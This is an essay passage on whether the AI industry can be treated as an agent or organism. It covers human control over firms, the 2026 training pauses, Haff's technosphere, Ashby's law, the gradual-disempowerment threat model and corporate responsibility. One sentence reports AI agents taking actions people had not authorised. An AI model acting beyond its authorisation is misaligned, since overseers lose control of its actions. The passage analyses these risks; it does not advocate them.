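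An owner can have a great deal of power over a start-up without supplying its judgements. If she hires professional managers, reads their report once a year and dismisses them when profits fall, the start-up's opinions about chips, prices and safety come from its staff. One way to test whether a start-up relies on its owner for its judgements would be to see what happens when she is out of contact for six months. A start-up that only repeats her views will stop making decisions or keep applying her last instructions to situations they don't fit, while one with its own procedures will form judgements about events she has never heard of.

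Control by insiders can be harder to detect. Insiders can use the strategic voting that Moen describes. If three founders agree on every vote in advance, their company might have elaborate procedures and still be little more than the three of them acting together.

Control by one person therefore weakens the case for agency when that person's judgements replace the company's. But less control doesn't necessarily make a system more of an agent. Nobody controls the weather, and it isn't an agent. The puppet objection doesn't apply to the AI industry because no one controls all of it, but that doesn't give the industry beliefs and goals of its own.

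### Animals that people breed

Human control has even less bearing on whether something is an organism. Commercial turkeys have such heavy breasts that the males can't mate properly, so farmers inseminate the hens by hand. The domestic silk moth has lost the ability to fly after thousands of years of breeding, and it depends on people for food and shelter. Both animals are still organisms, even though people decide which of them will have offspring and when.

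The farmer picks the parents, but the cells in the fertilised egg divide and form a beating heart without any instructions from him. In the complex, people do much of the construction as well as the choosing. If the complex is a doubtful organism, that is because it makes and maintains so little of itself without outside help. It would be just as doubtful if the people who build and maintain it took orders from nobody.

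Populations can still evolve by selection when humans control their breeding. A breeder who keeps the tamest foxes from each litter changes what it takes to have descendants, and tameness spreads because foxes inherit it. Similarly, if AI companies had lineages, they could still evolve even if governments decided which ones survived.

Human control doesn't remove an animal's interests. Farmers have bred dairy cows to produce more milk, and high-yielding cows are more prone to lameness and udder infections. The farmer's goals can conflict with what is good for the cow because the cow can suffer. Likewise, the fact that human goals shape a company doesn't prove that it lacks interests, but it isn't evidence that it has any.

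### Four degrees of control

When people ask whether anyone can control the AI complex, they may mean whether someone can stop it, steer it while it runs, redesign how it makes decisions, or replace it with something else that does the same job.

| Degree of control | One actor | Many actors together |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A board closes its datacentre | Governments agree to halt the training of the largest models |
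| Steering | A major customer asks for chips that use less power | Buyers insist on a common safety standard |
| Redesigning | Shareholders rewrite a company's articles | Legislatures change the duties of directors at every AI company |
| Replacing | A developer moves to another datacentre operator | Several countries pay for a second maker of lithography machines |

People who can stop, influence or replace one part of a system can't always do all three. A power company can stop a datacentre within seconds but has no say in which models run there. A customer with considerable influence over TSMC's production may have no other supplier to turn to. Replacing a datacentre operator is fairly easy, whereas a rival could take many years to replace ASML, even with generous funding.

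One actor differs most from many when it comes to stopping. Suppose five developers each do a fifth of the industry's work, and one of them uses its complete control over itself to stop. If the other four take over three-quarters of its customers' work, the industry's total falls by only 5 per cent, so the developer that stopped has very little control over the industry.

Firms that act together avoid the problem of substitution, but they need an agreement. If ten firms each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all ten will do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a firm is more likely to hold back if it sees the others doing so and less likely if it sees a rival cheating. An outside authority that can check on the firms and penalise cheating makes the agreement more likely to hold.

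Redesign is the most interesting of the four for agency. A company that changes its own voting rules changes how it will form later judgements, which few animals can do. If a legislature imposes the new rules, the company hasn't redesigned itself, but it may still make its own decisions under them, just as people make their own decisions with habits and values that others taught them.

### The pauses of 2026

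In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. This shows that a company's managers can stop part of its AI development, at least for a time. But it doesn't prove that AI companies are only tools, because the people who stopped the training were controllers within the companies, so the companies were restraining themselves. If the companies did so because of evidence about risk, they were responding to reasons, which Hess thinks a puppet can't do.

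Texas's pause on approving grid connections for datacentres is an example of outside control. A state can affect many firms at once, including firms that would never agree among themselves to slow down. But the pause does not affect datacentres that are already connected, and it applies only in Texas, so an operator that also has land in another state can build there. The pause limits where and how fast the industry grows more than it limits what the industry does.

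In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. A company makes this kind of pledge to control its own later decisions, but it can usually change the pledge, just as a person who resolves to stop smoking can change their mind. A legal duty is harder to escape because the company can't repeal it.

Anthropic's later pause is a reason not to read too much into the weaker pledge, because a company can stop without having promised to. The pledge matters more when stopping is expensive. If a developer expects to lose its best customers by pausing, a firm promise could still get its managers to pause, while a conditional one might not. When fear of rivals leads one developer after another to loosen its promises, competition that nobody controls is driving what they all do, as in Critch's production web.

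In the same year, AI agents also took actions that people had not authorised. This is a failure of control inside a company, and it doesn't show that people had lost control of the company itself.

These events cover only a small part of the table. They show that single actors can stop some of the work and limit some of the growth. Nobody tried to halt the whole industry, so the events don't show whether people could do it together.

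### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, argued in 2014 that people have much less control over technology than they suppose. He used the word "technosphere" for the worldwide network of transport, communication, power, finance and government, together with the people who take part in it. Viewed from outside, as a geologist might view it, the technosphere looks to Haff like a nearly autonomous system that limits what its human parts can do, although from inside it looks like something people built and direct.

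Haff set out six rules for the relation between people and large technological systems. Under his rule of impotence, most people can't significantly influence such systems. Under the rule of performance, most people have to do some work that helps keep the technosphere running, and under the rule of provision, the technosphere has to provide conditions in which most people can survive and work. The rules of performance and provision describe a mutual dependence. Someone who refuses to use electricity, roads or money soon finds it hard to live, and a technosphere that starved its workers would break down.

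His rule of control is more precise. A person can't control a technological system that has more kinds of behaviour than the person has. This resembles a law that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose 12 different things can go wrong in a datacentre, the manager has three possible responses, and no response gives the same result for two different problems. Then each response can produce the result she wants for at most one problem, so she can get that result for at most three of the 12. However she matches responses to problems, there will be at least four different results.

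Ashby's law helps to show where Haff's rule is strong and where it isn't. Steering a complicated system takes many different responses, and no individual has enough of them to steer the AI industry. But the law assumes that different problems lead to different results, and a master switch breaks that assumption because it turns a datacentre off whatever state it is in. A person with a single response can then control a very complicated machine, as long as she only wants to stop it. A manager can also add responses by hiring people or installing software, so an organisation may be able to do what one person can't.

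In *The technosphere in Earth System analysis* (2017), Jonathan Donges and colleagues criticised Haff's view of human agency as extreme, because it holds that the technosphere develops largely without regard to human intentions. That is hard to reconcile with efforts to set goals for sustainable development. They proposed modelling people, institutions and technologies as networks that shape one another over time, so that people's influence could grow or shrink with the circumstances.

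This is the better way to treat the question, because Haff's rule of impotence is about most people individually. A typical technician can't change the direction of the AI industry, just as a typical voter can't decide an election, but electorates still remove governments. Haff is right that good intentions aren't enough and that people who want to change a large system must reckon with what keeps it running, but he hasn't shown that organised groups can't change it. His argument also doesn't depend on the technosphere being an agent, since something can constrain people without wanting anything, as a river constrains those who live beside it.

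### Gradual disempowerment

Haff regards the loss of control as a general feature of large technology. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, predicts a more specific loss that AI could cause. Its premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A company has to pay its workers, and a government can't entirely ignore the taxpayers, soldiers and officials it relies on.

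If AI did most of this work more cheaply, both supports could weaken together. Suppose a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. It would lose most of its income if its workers stopped cooperating. If automation later reduces that share to 20 per cent and the rest comes from a few AI companies, the state will depend less on its workers' cooperation and more on the companies'. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil and need their citizens' consent less. The effects could also spread from one system to another, for example if AI companies used their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

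Of the three human roles, people would lose their role as components first. They would then find it harder to act as controllers or outside authorities, because their power in those roles rested partly on others needing their work. This argument differs from Haff's, whose rules of performance and provision assume that the technosphere will keep needing people. It also differs from the comparison between people and mitochondria, since a mitochondrion remains essential to its cell.

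Paul Christiano's objection to the production web also applies here, because AI systems that served their owners would warn them if the owners were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues, like Critch, think that competition between owners could still make all of them worse off. Such warnings would also do little for people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Modern states also look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and young children, so economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. But these people have relatives who work, and pensioners can vote, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed. The main dispute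 is over how far the other protections would hold up in that situation, which no country has yet faced.

Neither side of this dispute has to treat the AI industry as an agent. The loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not require anything that wants to take control.

### Would a corporate agent excuse its people?

An executive might welcome the idea that her company is an agent, because she could then blame the company instead of herself for a decision to release a dangerous model. If the vote was seven to two, she could also say that her own vote made no difference.

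This argument fails because all seven directors in the majority could make it, and then nobody would be responsible for a decision that seven people supported. Each of them knew what the motion would do, helped to pass it, and could have voted against it. A director can be responsible for her part even if she couldn't have changed the result, just as someone who helps six others push a car off a cliff is partly responsible for the wreck, even if the six could have done it without him.

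Members of a company can still be responsible for what it does, even when the company is responsible too. List gives the example of Exxon, whose scientists accurately predicted global warming in the 1970s and 1980s, but which later spent decades publicly disparaging such research. He thinks some individuals may well deserve blame, and that the company does too, even after all its managers and employees have changed. If the company weren't an agent, nobody would be left to hold responsible once those individuals had retired or died.

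An agent also needs more than free will to deserve blame. List thinks chimpanzees have a basic form of free will, but we don't hold them morally responsible, because they can't judge their actions by moral standards. A company can do this if its procedures allow for it. Its board can ask whether a release would be wrong as well as whether it would be profitable, and act on the answer. A supply chain has no meeting where anyone could ask this, so it can't deserve blame the way a company can.

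*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a note in the *William & Mary Law Review*, argues that corporations have no minds and so can't exercise free will, although criminal law holds them liable. It acknowledges that no satisfactory theory resolves this contradiction, and it doesn't offer one. If the note is right, the executive's excuse fails because there is no corporate agent to blame.

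Punishing only the company can leave responsible individuals unpunished. Suppose a court fines a developer 100 million dollars and the developer has 100 million shares. The fine costs shareholders a dollar a share, but a director who pushed for the release, collected a bonus and left without owning any shares loses nothing. If the court punishes only the director, the company may keep the bonus scheme that encouraged her and appoint someone who will do the same.

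People in the complex are responsible according to their role and what they could do. A data worker who labels images knows little about the product and has little power to change it. An engineer who sees a failed safety test can report it. A director can vote against the release, and a legislator can require the test. Some of these people will have very little to answer for because they lack knowledge or power, whether or not the company above them is an agent.

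Autonomous AI systems could leave nobody responsible if they cause harm that nobody at the company foresaw. List proposes that regulators should allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if somebody has agreed to take on liability for what they do. The firms in a supply chain could agree on who is liable before a model goes into use. The developer might be liable for the model's behaviour, the datacentre operator for its security and the chip designer for faults in the hardware. An injured person would then know whom to sue, without having to prove that the supply chain was itself an agent.
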